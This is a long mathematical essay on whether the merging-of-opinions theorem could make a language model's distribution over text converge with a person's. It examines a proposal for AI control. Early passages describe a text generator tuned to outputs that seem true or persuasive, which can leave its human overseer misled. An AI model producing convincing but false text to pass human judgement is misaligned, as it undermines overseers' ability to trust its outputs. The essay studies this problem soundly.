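# Mutually dominated priors and the convergence of a model's distribution over text with a human's

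## What would it mean for a model's distribution over text to converge with a person's?

A language model is a computer program that uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It writes by drawing a token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. People also have expectations about text, so a reader halfway through a recipe expects an oven temperature more than a line of Greek. The model's probabilities are not guaranteed to match a person's expectations.

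In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem on the merging of opinions, which states that two learners who start with different beliefs and see the same data will come to agree about the future if their priors are "mutually dominated". This means that neither learner rules out anything the other considers possible. In May 2023 David Johnston, who writes about the control of AI systems, proposed that a language model's distribution over text might converge with a person's in this way, though he doubted that the condition on priors would be easy to meet.

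### Johnston's problem

Johnston starts with an ordinary mistake. Someone plans to ask a powerful AI system to make them rich. They forecast the outcome from what they know about rich people's lives, decide they like that outcome, and go ahead. The damage comes from the gap between their forecast and that of a better forecaster, whom Johnston calls Cassandra. She would have accounted for a machine doing the work, and given real weight to an outcome in which the money arrives and the person's life gets worse, and to another in which the system has learned to make money, but not for the person who asked.

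Johnston reduces this to a problem about text. Suppose a person mistakes true writing for false 1% of the time, and false for true 1% of the time, at least for the kind of writing they normally read. Someone then trains a text generator to produce whatever the person judges true. Its output may be varied and 99% true, true but trivial, often false but convincing, or false and not even convincing.

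A person who is good at judging whether texts are true can still be misled by a generator whose distribution over texts differs from theirs. Suppose the person accepts 99% of true texts and 1% of false ones. If half of the texts they usually meet are true, then 99% of the texts that seem true to them are true. If they judge 10,000 texts from a generator whose raw output is true 1% of the time, with the same error rates, they will accept 99 of the 100 true texts and 99 of the 9,900 false ones. Half of the texts that seem true will then be false, although the person expects only 1% from experience. If the generator's distribution over texts were identical to the person's, the same share of true-seeming texts would be true in both, and experience would be a sound guide.

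Two assumptions let Johnston treat this as a question about distributions alone. First, he assumes that the same text has the same consequences whether a person or a generator writes it. This is roughly true for a chatbot, but less so for a system that runs experiments to reach an answer, because the experiments have effects of their own. Second, he assumes that the generator writes by sampling from its own probability distribution, so anyone who knew that distribution could predict the text as well as possible.

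Johnston had worked with the same ideas in November 2022, in *When can a mimic surprise you?*. He defines a mimic as a system that learns a probability distribution over a sequence of inputs and samples from it to produce outputs of the same type. In one of his examples, a reader knows from long experience how often a book with 4.8 stars on Amazon is good. If the mimic's distribution matches the reader's, and careful tuning makes the mimic produce 4.8-star books, those books should be good about as often as the reader expects. Johnston gave 45% credence to the claim that such tuning works roughly this way, and expected the claim almost never to hold in every detail.

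Another example from *When can a mimic surprise you?* shows the reason for separating text from its effects. Suppose 1% of books persuade a random reader of their thesis, and these persuasive books cover all sorts of topics. Somebody who trains the mimic until its books nearly always persuade may get only books arguing that the sky is blue. The operator was right about persuasive books in general, but that knowledge didn't help, because the training had selected the few texts that persuade almost everyone. Agreement about text would therefore not be enough to settle what the would-be millionaire needs to know.

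### The infant brain and the untrained network

Nobody knows how to write down a person's distribution over texts and copy it into a machine, but Johnston suggests that this may not be necessary. A person begins with an infant brain, which amounts to very broad guesses about what might be meaningful language, and refines those guesses by listening and reading. A language model begins with a network's starting weights, which also amount to very broad guesses, and refines them in pretraining, the long first phase of training in which it learns to predict a huge body of text. If the merging theorem applies, the two distributions can converge even if the starting guesses differ greatly about which texts are likely, as long as they agree about which are possible.

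This is a much weaker requirement than copying an adult mind, which explains the idea's appeal. How weak it is depends on what "possible" means for a learner with an endless supply of text, and the everyday sense of the word is misleading here.

### Events, priors and domination

If a fair coin is tossed forever, each particular sequence of heads and tails has probability zero, because one half is multiplied by itself without end. Yet some sequence must occur. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) use this case in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* to show why probabilities over endless sequences have to attach to sets of sequences. There are too many sequences to list one after another, so we can't find the probability of a set by adding up the zeros of its members. An event is a set of outcomes that has a probability, such as "the first toss is heads",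 which has probability one half. For text, events include "the third token is *whale*" and "the word *whale* occurs infinitely often". A probability distribution over token sequences gives every such event a number between zero and one.

A learner's prior is the distribution it has before it sees any data. After each piece of data, the learner updates by keeping the part of its distribution that is consistent with the data and rescaling it so that the probabilities sum to one. The QuantEcon lecture *Merging of Opinions* follows two agents who watch tosses of the same coin without knowing its bias. The sceptic initially gives heads a probability of 1/9, and the optimist 8/9. After n tosses with k heads, the sceptic's probability for the next head is (1 + k)/(9 + n) and the optimist's is (8 + k)/(9 + n). If 65 of the first 100 tosses come up heads, the sceptic's probability rises from 0.11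 to 0.61 and the optimist's falls from 0.89 to 0.67.

A distribution P dominates another distribution Q if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Mathematicians then say that Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, and write Q ≪ P. For example, suppose a strict reader is certain that in English the letter *u* follows every *q*. A lenient reader averages the strict reader's distribution with one that gives positive probability to *Iraq* and *Qatar*. Her distribution dominates his, because she gives every event at least half the probability he does, so any event she gives probability zero must have probability zero for him too. His does not dominate hers, because he gives probability zero to a *q* appearing before a letter other than *u*, and she doesn't. If *Qatar* turns up in the text, she can update by Bayes' rule, but he can't because he would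 have to divide by zero.

Two distributions are mutually dominated, or equivalent, when each dominates the other. The sceptic and the optimist are an example because each spreads some belief, however unevenly, over every bias between zero and one. Any event with probability zero for one therefore has probability zero for the other. As QuantEcon puts it, such agents can disagree about probabilities, but neither rules out an event that the other considers possible.

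### One document or an endless stream

The phrase "distribution over text" can refer to two different objects. Du and colleagues define a language model in the usual way, as a distribution over finite strings. A model can fail to fit that definition even if its next-token probabilities are all valid. One of their examples starts in a state where it writes *a* with probability 0.7, stops with probability 0.1, and otherwise writes *b*, after which it can never stop. The probabilities of all its finite strings add up to one third, and the remaining two thirds is the probability that it never stops. They also prove that models built on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, stop with probability one, so a single draw from such a model is a document.

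The merging theorem concerns the other object, a distribution over an endless stream of tokens or documents. QuantEcon states the theorem for sequences x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, where each item can be of almost any type, and Johnston's examples use whole books as items. The stream has to be endless because the theorem describes what happens as shared data keep accumulating, and a single document eventually ends.

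Mutual domination is a stricter condition for infinite streams of text than for single documents. Finite documents can be listed one by one, so two distributions over them are mutually dominated if they give positive probability to the same documents. Two distributions over streams must give probability zero to the same events, including events that no finite stretch of text could settle, such as the word *whale* recurring forever.

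### How a learner defines a prior over streams

An untrained network does not come with beliefs about everything it might ever read. It has weights and, when somebody trains it, a rule for changing them. That is enough to fix a prior. Let the network predict the first token, let it learn from that token, let it predict the second with its changed weights, and so on. The probability of any opening stretch of text is then the product of the successive predictions:

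P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here each factor is the network's prediction after training on everything before that point. Du and colleagues show that such products determine the probability of every event about the stream. They assign the probability of each stretch to the set of all streams that begin with it, and a theorem of Carathéodory then extends these values uniquely to all other events. Their construction allows a prediction to depend on the past in any way, including through changes in the weights.

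The prior in question therefore belongs to the starting network *together with* its learning rule, and it can differ completely from the output of the untrained network. For example, in a language with two tokens, *a* and *b*, a learner could give *a* the probability (1 + k)/(2 + n) after seeing k *a*'s among n tokens. Before any data, it gives each token a probability of one half. A network frozen in that state would keep giving each token one half, so it would give the text *aaa* a probability of 1/8, whereas the learner gives it 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. The frozen network also gives probability one to the share of *a*'s converging to exactly one half, while the learner gives this probability zero because it spreads probability evenly over all possible shares. So neither dominates the other, although their first predictions are the same.

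The difference can be large in real networks. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) state the principle that any strategy for successive prediction defines a model of the whole dataset, and apply it to image labels. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a predictor that gives each of the ten digits an equal chance and never learns needs about 199,000 bits to encode the 60,000 labels, so it gives the correct list a probability of about 2 to the power of minus 199,000. A network that they retrained as the labels came in needed about 4,100 bits, which nobody would have foreseen from its first guesses alone. This result is somewhat favorable to the method, since they report the best of several networks and settings, and labels are simpler than prose.

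More recent work specifies what must be fixed before the predictions are well defined. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, write the total loss on successive predictions as a function of the starting weights and the training algorithm, and count the learning-rate schedule and all other settings as part of the algorithm. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) similarly lists the network's architecture, its starting weights, the optimizer (the procedure that changes the weights) and the optimizer's settings. Changing any of these may change the prior over streams.

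The same holds on the human side of Johnston's analogy. What a newborn expects to hear is only the first factor in the product. The infant's prior, if there is one, includes everything the child would expect after every possible course of listening and reading.

### Where the picture is too neat

Engineers do not train models on text in the order anyone would read it. They shuffle the texts, process them in batches, and may go through the same text more than once. Batching causes little trouble, because Donoway and colleagues score every example in a batch with the weights from before the update, so one batch acts as one large step. The order of the examples affects the total, but with random shuffling it adds noise without changing the expected value. Repeated passes need more care, because their measure of successive prediction counts each example only at its first appearance. One can instead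 treat the extra passes as part of the learning rule, as Blier and Ollivier allow, by retraining on all the data so far before each new prediction, in any way that has a definite stopping point. This gives a valid prior, but for a learner that nobody runs at the scale of a modern language model.

A prior over endless streams requires a rule for what to do after any amount of text, but a training run with a planned length has no rule for what to do after it ends. A company normally releases the trained model with its weights fixed, so the model responds to the text in front of it but no longer learns from that text as it did in training. The learner's forecast of the distant future would include all the weight changes that the future text would cause, while samples from the released model leave them out. This omission may hardly matter for a page of output, but it does matter for a theorem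 about the whole future.

Multiplying predictions together makes the learner consistent in one narrow sense, because each prediction is by construction what its prior implies given the data so far. The beliefs a model expresses about a question may still be inconsistent with each other. *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* measures these inconsistencies and finds that updating by non-Bayesian rules of thumb often leads to better results on later tasks than exact Bayesian updating. It takes this as evidence that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong in some way.

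A distribution over text is harder to attribute to a person than to a network, which produces numbers. No one has a probability for every paragraph they might read, and a reader who finds a sentence odd may have no more exact judgement than that. *When can a mimic surprise you?* avoids this problem by describing the operator as a skilled forecaster with good priors who updates them sensibly. In 2023, Johnston listed as an open question whether people making important decisions come close enough to Bayesian reasoning for the theorem to apply. The human prior is best understood as an idealisation, useful if a person's expectations behave roughly as though they came from such a prior.

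### Enough data, and the same data

Granting all this, Johnston's proposal has two requirements. First, the priors must be mutually dominated. He said this would not be easy, and left open whether the science of 2023 could achieve it at all. Second, the two learners must share enough data, with no fixed limit on how much that is. In *When can a mimic surprise you?* he points out that convergence after a finite amount of data is little use if the amount is enormous, and that the learners might agree quickly on whether a text does its job but slowly on whether it is safe.

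"Share" may be the more awkward word, since a child and a model do not receive the same data. A child hears speech from people who point at things and answer back, and starts reading only after years of it. A model gets mostly written text from the internet, and more of it than anyone could read. Someone who read 120,000 words a day for seventy years would finish about three billion words, while training sets for large models now contain trillions of tokens.

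Similar data can't fully replace the same data, even in the simplest case. Suppose that the sceptic and the optimist each watch their own 10,000 tosses of one coin, which lands heads 65% of the time. Their forecasts of the next toss will be nearly identical. But each still has an uncertainty of about 0.005 in the coin's bias, and their estimates typically differ by about 0.007. According to QuantEcon, forecasts of the whole future converge only if the gap between the estimates becomes small compared with the uncertainty. With separate samples, both shrink at the same rate. So however long the two watch, at the typical gap there is always some event about the long-run share of heads to which they give probabilities about 0.5 apart.

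In 2022, Johnston considered a mismatch in which the model sees each book in full and the person sees only a few facts about it, such as its genre. He notes that the simple argument for convergence then fails, because the person has not observed what the model has. He recovers a weaker result, that the person's forecasts approach those the model's distribution would give someone who knew only those facts. To get agreement with what the model actually produces, he suggests also assuming that the order of the books carries no information. Neither approach fits a child very well, because the child's evidence is not a summary of the model's. Much of it, including pointing and answering back, never reached the internet as text.

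## What does the merging theorem promise, and to whom?

Blackwell and Dubins compare two learners who have read the same opening stretch of a stream. Call them Paula, whose prior is P, and Quentin, whose prior is Q. After n tokens, each has an updated forecast of everything still to come. The total variation distance between their forecasts is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event:

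dₙ = sup |P(E | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(E | x₁, …, xₙ)|

Here "sup" (supremum) means, in effect, the maximum over all events E about the rest of the stream. The distance is zero if the forecasts are identical, and one if Paula is certain of something that Quentin is certain will not happen. The theorem itself is short:

If Q ≪ P, then dₙ → 0 with Q-probability one.

If Paula's prior dominates Quentin's, then Quentin should be certain that their forecasts of the whole future will become as close as anyone likes. This agreement is strong because, as *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) emphasises, it covers all future events. For text, these include whether the next word is *whale*, whether whales come up in the next thousand pages, and whether the word ever disappears for good. Once the distance between their forecasts has fallen to 0.01, Paula must give a probability between 29% and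 31% to any event that Quentin gives 30%.

The theorem also relies on countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an endless list of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, show how merging can fail without it. In a simplified version of their example, Quentin thinks that a source will toss a fair coin forever to choose between *a* and *b*. Paula gives half her belief to the same view and half to the view that the source will at some point switch to writing only *a*'s, but she gives probability zero to the switch coming at any particular token. Her prior dominates his. Yet a long mixed text is no evidence against the switch, because she gave probability zero to it having come by then. So she gives the switch a probability of one half forever, while Quentin gives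 it zero.

A prior built by multiplying successive predictions can't contain beliefs like Paula's, because the extension from finite stretches to all events is countably additive. But people might hold such beliefs, and Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice don't forbid them.

### One-sided and mutual domination

The theorem gives its guarantee to the learner whose prior is dominated by the other's. The guarantee may be of little use to the other learner, as an exercise from QuantEcon shows. Suppose Quentin is sure that a coin favours tails, and spreads his belief evenly over all probabilities of heads between zero and one half. Paula spreads hers evenly between zero and one. She gives every event at least half the probability he does, so her prior dominates his. His does not dominate hers, because he gives probability zero to heads making up more than half of the tosses in the long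 run, and she gives it probability one half.

Quentin is therefore certain that they will come to agree, but Paula gives agreement a probability of only one half. At every stage, the distance between their forecasts equals her current probability that the coin favours heads. The distance goes to zero if the coin favours tails and to one if it favours heads. When QuantEcon simulated 40 coins drawn from Paula's prior and tossed each 3,000 times, every distance ended within 0.004 of zero or one.

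Quentin gives both heads and tails some probability on every toss, so no single toss surprises him very much, and he can update by Bayes' rule forever. If the coin lands heads 75% of the time, his beliefs concentrate near one half and stay there. The strict reader who has ruled out *Qatar* finds out that something is wrong when the word appears, but Quentin can go on reading without any such moment. The theorem reassures the learner who has ruled out more, perhaps wrongly.

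If each prior dominates the other, the theorem applies twice, with the roles swapped. The distance is the same whichever learner comes first, so both are certain that it will go to zero. Johnston uses this version in *Opinion merging for AI control*, where he writes that the two distributions will eventually agree "with probability 1, according to both agents". If the model's prior were merely broader than the person's, the person would be certain of eventual agreement, but the model's prior might give it a much lower probability.

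### Bets that both sides expect to win

Blackwell and Dubins proved the theorem with fairly advanced mathematics. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, found a proof that needs little more than a law of large numbers. They suppose that the learners never stop disagreeing and show that P then can't dominate Q.

Suppose Quentin gives positive probability to the possibility that he and Paula will disagree infinitely often, by more than some fixed amount ε, about the probability of an event. At one such point, Paula gives a probability of 0.6 to the word *whale* appearing in the next thousand words, and Quentin gives it 0.4. Paula bets Quentin five dollars at even odds that the word will appear. Each gives a probability of 0.6 to winning, so each expects to gain 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 dollar.

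They can find such a bet whenever they disagree. If Paula's probability is p and Quentin's is a lower number q, he pays her (2 − p − q)/(p − q) dollars if the event happens, and she pays him (p + q)/(p − q) dollars if it doesn't. Each again expects to gain one dollar. If Quentin's probability is higher, they swap sides. Since their probabilities differ by more than ε, neither pays more than 2/ε dollars.

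Some disagreements concern events that no finite text can settle, and a bet on such an event would never pay out. But Miller and Sanchirico show that if two learners differ by more than ε about some event, they also differ by more than ε about an event that a finite stretch of text will settle. Paula and Quentin bet on the second event. They wait until each bet is settled before making the next, which makes the results uncorrelated.

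A law of large numbers applies because the bets are uncorrelated and the payments have an upper limit. Paula is certain that if the disagreements never stop, her average gain per bet will approach one dollar, while Quentin is certain that she will lose an average approaching one dollar. Suppose Quentin gives endless disagreement a positive probability. Then he also gives a positive probability to the event that the disagreements never stop and Paula's average loss approaches one dollar. Paula gives this event probability zero, so her prior does not dominate his. If her prior does dominate his, Quentin must therefore give endless disagreement probability zero, as the theorem states.

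The more usual proof, which QuantEcon sets out in full, uses the ratio Zₙ = Q(x₁, …, xₙ)/P(x₁, …, xₙ) of the probabilities that the two priors gave in advance to the text that arrived. If P dominates Q, then with Q-probability one this ratio converges to a finite limit Z greater than zero. By Bayes' rule, the two forecasts of the remaining stream differ by a factor of Z/Zₙ. The forecasts are far apart if later text could still change the ratio a great deal, but as Zₙ approaches Z, the factor approaches one. The distance between the forecasts is exactly dₙ = E[|Z − Zₙ|]/(2Zₙ), where E is Paula's expectation given the text so far. The limit Z need not be one, so the learners can agree about the future even if they gave very different probabilities to the past text.

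### How long agreement takes

The sceptic and the optimist, who start by giving heads probabilities of 1/9 and 8/9, show how fast merging can be in an easy case. The sceptic's prior over the coin's bias p is Beta(1,8), with density 8(1 − p)⁷, and the optimist's is Beta(8,1), with density 8p⁷. An endless series of tosses would reveal the bias, so the distance between their forecasts of the whole future equals the distance between their beliefs about p.

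The distance starts at 0.99. In a run that QuantEcon simulated with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, it was 0.23 after 600 tosses. Heads had come up in 64.3% of the tosses, so the sceptic gave the next head a probability of about 0.635 and the optimist about 0.647. Their forecasts therefore differed by about 0.01 for the next toss but by 0.23 over the long run. They disagreed most about whether the share of heads would end up above roughly 0.641, which the sceptic gave a probability of about 38% and the optimist about 62%. They also never came to agree about the past, since the optimist's prior had given those 600 tosses about 59 times the probability that the sceptic's had.

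For this coin, the average distance after n tosses is close to 5.85/√n. The exact averages are 0.519 after 100 tosses, 0.183 after 1,000 and 0.058 after 10,000. Halving the distance takes four times as many tosses, so reaching 0.01 would take about 340,000, which is slow for a problem with only one unknown number.

Less balanced coins take longer. QuantEcon also drew 80 biases from the sceptic's prior and simulated a series of tosses for each. The mean distance was 0.489 after 500 tosses and 0.299 after 2,000, when about a third of the runs still had a distance of at least 0.30. In the slowest runs, the coin landed heads less than 0.4% of the time. The optimist considers such a coin possible, but his prior density at 0.4% is about 10⁻¹⁶, so he must see a great many tails before his beliefs shift that far. Mutual domination does not capture this difference, because it depends only on whether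 a probability is zero.

The theorem gives no bound on how long merging takes. Suppose Paula and Quentin agree about everything except whether a source will switch from English to Latin after its trillionth token. Paula gives the switch a probability of 0.5, Quentin gives it 0.9, and nothing in the English text bears on the question. Their priors are mutually dominated, but the distance between their forecasts stays at 0.4 for a trillion tokens, then drops to zero. For any amount of training text, one can construct a pair of priors that meets the theorem's conditions but hasn't begun to merge by the end of the text.

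Agreement need not improve steadily either. Paula and Quentin are reading a detective story with five suspects. Paula gives each suspect a probability of 1/5. Quentin rules out the first, gives the next three 1/5 each and gives the fifth 2/5. The distance between them is 0.2. Then a chapter reveals whether the culprit is among the first two or the last three. If it is one of the first two, Quentin is certain that it is the second, Paula gives each a probability of 1/2, and the distance rises to 0.5. If it is one of the last three, the distance falls to 1/6. Before the chapter, Quentin would expect a distance of 0.233 and Paula would expect 0.3, so both expect the new evidence to move them further apart before a later chapter brings them together. This example adapts a calculation by QuantEcon, which found no such rise for the sceptic and the optimist in any state it checked over the first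 400 tosses.

Johnston's use of the theorem also raises the question of how small the distance has to be. The distance limits the difference between two probabilities but does little to limit their ratio. At a distance of 0.01, an outcome that a person considers a one-in-a-thousand risk could have a probability of 1.1% under the model, eleven times as high. Tuning makes this worse because it selects only certain texts. Suppose that only 1% of texts meet some request under both distributions. A distance of 0.01 would then allow all of the person's texts of this kind to be harmless and all of the model's to be harmful. The person's expectations would be a useful guide to the model's texts of this kind only if the distance were well below 0.01.

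### Streams to which both learners give probability zero

The merging theorem doesn't apply to the simulation with the 65% coin. With probability one, the coin's share of heads converges to exactly 0.65. The sceptic and the optimist each spread their belief smoothly over all biases, so each assigns probability zero to the share converging to that exact number. The theorem guarantees merging except on a set of streams to which both assign probability zero, and that set could include every stream the coin would produce.

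The sceptic and the optimist do come to agree about this coin, but for another reason. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem implies that, with enough tosses, each learner's belief about the bias forms a narrow bell curve around the observed share of heads. The curve's centre and width depend almost entirely on the tosses, not the prior, so the two learners end up with nearly the same curve, whichever bias between zero and one the coin has.

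No general rule ensures that another theorem will cover the streams that the merging theorem leaves out. Suppose that Paula and Quentin read a stream of *a*'s and *b*'s. Until the first *b*, Paula gives a probability of 1/2 to the next token being *b*, and Quentin gives it 2/3. After the first *b*, both treat every later token as the toss of a fair coin. Both are certain that a *b* will eventually come, and each gives a positive probability to its first coming at any given place, so their priors are mutually dominated. Their forecasts are identical after the first *b*, but if the source produces only *a*'s, they stay 1/6 apart forever. This is consistent with the theorem, since both gave probability zero to a stream of only *a*'s.

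Real text poses the same difficulty, because people wrote it for their own reasons and nobody drew it from a child's prior or an untrained network's. Both learners can believe with probability one that they will come to agree, but their beliefs may leave out the kind of text that is actually coming. A guarantee about real text needs a third distribution, R, for the process that produces it. If P dominates Q and Q dominates R, then the streams on which Paula and Quentin fail to merge have probability zero under Q, and therefore also under R, so the two will merge on real text with probability one. This adds a third requirement to the two that Johnston lists, which is that the priors cover the real source of the text.

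Pomatto and colleagues describe a second reading of the theorem, in which Q is the process that generates the data. If a learner's prior P dominates that process, the learner's forecasts become accurate with probability one under Q. This is a stronger result than agreement with another learner, as the 65% coin shows. Someone who knew the coin's bias would be certain that the share of heads converges to 0.65, while the sceptic and the optimist would always give that event probability zero. Each of them therefore stays at a distance of one from the fully informed forecast, even though they merge with each other and their forecasts of the next toss approach the truth.

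The gap matters more when a learner has more to find out. According to QuantEcon, a theorem of Joseph Doob's guarantees that learners eventually discover the true parameter unless it lies in a set to which their prior gives probability zero. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1986 that this exception can be serious in models with infinitely many parameters. In one of their cases, a learner estimates the centre of a distribution whose shape is also unknown, and the learner's beliefs can settle on the wrong value even when the prior appears to cover the true one. Nobody knows a short list of numbers that would specify the distribution of human writing, so text may well be closer to these cases than to coin tosses.

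### Does the condition assume the conclusion?

Miller and Sanchirico developed their betting proof to question the theorem's usefulness. Economists had relied heavily on the theorem, most notably Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who argued in 1993 that the players of a repeated game will learn to predict one another if their beliefs rule out nothing that can happen. Miller and Sanchirico think this condition is about as strong as the agreement it's supposed to explain, even though it sounds like simple open-mindedness.

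They argue partly by picturing a prior as a tree. Each branching point is a possible text so far, with a forecast of the next token written beside it. Bayes' rule only converts between these forecasts and the prior they define, and doesn't make forecasts at distant points resemble each other. If someone filled in Paula's and Quentin's trees separately at random, we would have no reason to expect the two sets of forecasts to become more alike further along the branches. If domination guarantees that they will, it must already impose a great deal of structure on both trees.

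The betting proof shows that if Paula is certain some quantity will settle at a particular value, and her prior dominates Quentin's, he must be certain that it will settle at the same value. This applies to the share of sentences containing *whale*, the average length of a paragraph, her average winnings in any series of bets, and every other quantity definable on an endless text. If there were only finitely many texts, learners could avoid all such conflicts by giving each one positive probability, but they can't do this for endless streams. Miller and Sanchirico conclude that the condition is "the economic and behavioral equivalent of convergence" unless there is some independent account of how people come to satisfy it.

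A later result largely confirms this suspicion. Pomatto and colleagues prove that if P gives every finite stretch of text a positive probability and merges with Q, then P must dominate Q. The proof for ordinary countably additive priors is short. Suppose P doesn't dominate Q, so Paula gives some event probability zero and Quentin gives it, say, 0.2. However much they read, Paula's probability stays at zero, because she never sees anything she had thought impossible and updating can't raise a probability of zero. Quentin's probability will change as he reads, but before reading he must expect it to be 0.2 on average at any later time. It must therefore be at least 0.1 with a probability of at least 0.1. So at every stage, Quentin's prior gives at least a 10% chance that the distance between their forecasts is 0.1 or more, and the forecasts do not merge.

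The requirement about finite stretches rules out cases where a learner observes something it gave probability zero. Bayes' rule doesn't apply then, so the learner could adopt any new belief, including the other learner's. Outside such cases, domination is necessary and sufficient for forecasts of the whole future to merge. Weaker kinds of agreement, such as agreement about the next token, are possible without domination.

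Mathematicians usually welcome a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. The theorem does establish a result that isn't obvious beforehand, that the *size* of an initial disagreement doesn't matter in the end, provided neither learner gives zero probability to an event that the other gives positive probability. The objection has more force against using the theorem as a reason to expect two particular learners to agree. Johnston hopes for initial agreement between a network and an infant brain. By the result of Pomatto and colleagues, this is equivalent to the eventual agreement he wants to secure, at least if each learner gives every finite text some probability.

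The best reply is that some learners meet the condition without special effort. Miller and Sanchirico acknowledge this in a note and credit the point to Blackwell and Dubins. Mutual domination is a reasonable assumption if both learners are sure that the observations are independent draws from one distribution described by a finite number of parameters. For a coin of unknown bias, QuantEcon shows that the ratio of the two priors on a complete stream is the ratio of their densities at the long-run share of heads. Two priors with positive densities everywhere between zero and one are therefore mutually dominated, however different their shapes. Anyone can check this from the two densities without first finding out whether the learners will agree.

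The same argument works for sources much more complicated than coins. Suppose two learners consider the same family of text sources, each specified by a list of parameters, and both give positive density to every setting of those parameters. An event has probability zero for either learner only if almost every source in the family gives it probability zero, so the two priors are mutually dominated. This would be true of two ideal Bayesian learners who averaged over all possible weights of the same network. A child and a transformer do not obviously share such a family, and ordinary training does not average over all possible weights.

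Learners who share a family also agree on a lot from the start. Miller and Sanchirico make this complaint about a related proposal, in which both learners give positive probability to each stream on the same list. They argue that this only moves the problem to the choice of list, and that most of the learning is already done when learners start with so much agreement. They make the same objection to the stricter condition that Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth. They recommend looking for restrictions on beliefs that are based on how people actually behave, rather than abandoning the theorem. For Johnston's proposal, that would mean looking for evidence about what human learners and neural networks rule out.

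## Is it enough that a model gives every text some probability?

A language model seems to meet the condition on priors automatically. At each step the network computes a score sᵢ for every possible next token, and its output layer, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

An exponential is never zero, so every token gets a positive probability at every step. The probability of a finite text is a product of these probabilities, so it is positive too, even for gibberish. In *Opinion merging for AI control*, Johnston requires the machine to give positive probability to "precisely the same things" as the person. If the person also rules out no finite text, the two appear to agree about what is possible before they read anything.

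This argument is nearly right for single documents but fails for endless streams. For a stream, giving every finite text a positive probability guarantees only local domination, meaning domination on events that can be decided from a finite stretch of text.

### Single documents, and texts that never end

Two distributions are mutually dominated over single documents if both put all their probability on finite documents and give every finite document positive probability.

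A model with a softmax can still put some of its probability on documents that never end. A model finishes a document by drawing a special end-of-text token, and Du and colleagues construct a small network that can draw this token at every step but may never do so. Its only ordinary token is *a*. The probability of stopping is 1/2 at the first step, then 0.27, 0.12, 0.05 and so on. These probabilities shrink so fast that finite documents have a total probability of only about 0.702. The other 0.298 is the probability that the model writes *a* forever.

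Another of their networks stops with probability 1/2 at the first step, then 1/3, then 1/4. The probability that it has not stopped after T steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1). This goes to zero, so the network stops with probability one, although the average length of its documents is infinite. Both networks give every finite string of *a*'s a positive probability. But an endless text has probability zero under this network and 0.298 under the other, so they are not mutually dominated.

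Du and colleagues call a model tight if it stops with probability one. Let pₜ be the probability that the model stops at step t, given that it has not stopped before. The model is tight exactly when some pₜ equals one or the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is infinite. This is because the probability that the model never stops is the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…. If every pₜ is below one, this product is zero exactly when the sum is infinite.

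Transformers pass this test because the vectors inside them stay within a bounded region, however long the text. The score of the end-of-text token can therefore fall only so far below the other scores, and its probability always stays above some fixed positive minimum. That minimum may be tiny, but any positive minimum ensures that the text eventually ends, with probability 1. If the minimum were one in a million, documents could average as many as a million tokens.

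So any two transformers that share a vocabulary are mutually dominated over single documents. The same is true of a transformer and a person who rules out no finite document and is certain that every document ends. The objection therefore holds for single documents.

### Two writers who differ by one percentage point

Suppose Paula and Quentin write endless texts using only the words *yes* and *no*. Paula writes *yes* with probability 0.50 each time and Quentin with probability 0.51, both regardless of earlier words. Miller and Sanchirico introduce their argument with the same kind of pair of probabilities, one half and one half plus ε.

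Both writers give every finite text a positive probability. With probability one, however, the share of *yes* converges to 0.50 in Paula's stream and to 0.51 in Quentin's. Convergence to 0.50 therefore has probability one under her distribution P and zero under his distribution Q, so P and Q are mutually singular. Raising the minimum probability a model may give a token wouldn't prevent this, since neither writer ever gives a word a probability below 0.49.

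The Hellinger affinity measures how much two distributions overlap, and it makes the path from finite texts to streams easier to follow. For distributions over a list of outcomes x, it is

ρ = Σₓ √(P(x) × Q(x))

The affinity equals one if the distributions are identical and zero if they are singular. For a single word from Paula and Quentin, it is √(0.50 × 0.51) + √(0.50 × 0.49), or about 0.99995. When the words are independent, the affinities multiply, because the square root of a product is the product of the square roots. The affinity for n words is therefore about 0.99995ⁿ.

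A low affinity forces the total variation distance to be high. For each outcome, the smaller of the two probabilities is at most √(P(x) × Q(x)). The smaller probabilities add up to one minus the distance, so the distance is at least 1 − ρ. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, give this bound in an equivalent form, together with an upper bound of √(2(1 − ρ)). For the two writers, the numbers are as follows:

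| Words | Affinity | Lower bound on distance | Actual distance (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.951 | 0.049 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.606 | 0.394 | 0.68 |
| 100,000 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

The writers would be hard to tell apart after one page. After 100,000 words, about the length of a novel, someone who guesses "Quentin" whenever *yes* makes up more than 50.5% of the text will be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

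Either writer could produce any finite text, but the ratio of their probabilities has no upper limit. A text of 100,000 words is about 490 million times as probable under P as under Q if it has exactly 50,000 *yes*'s, and about 490 million times as probable under Q as under P if it has 51,000. Mayer (2024), in *A characterization of mutual absolute continuity of probability measures*, restates the general rule. Two priors that give every finite text a positive probability are mutually dominated exactly when the ratio Q/P converges to a finite number above zero, with probability one under both. This ratio goes to zero along Paula's streams and to infinity along Quentin's, so P and Q are not mutually dominated.

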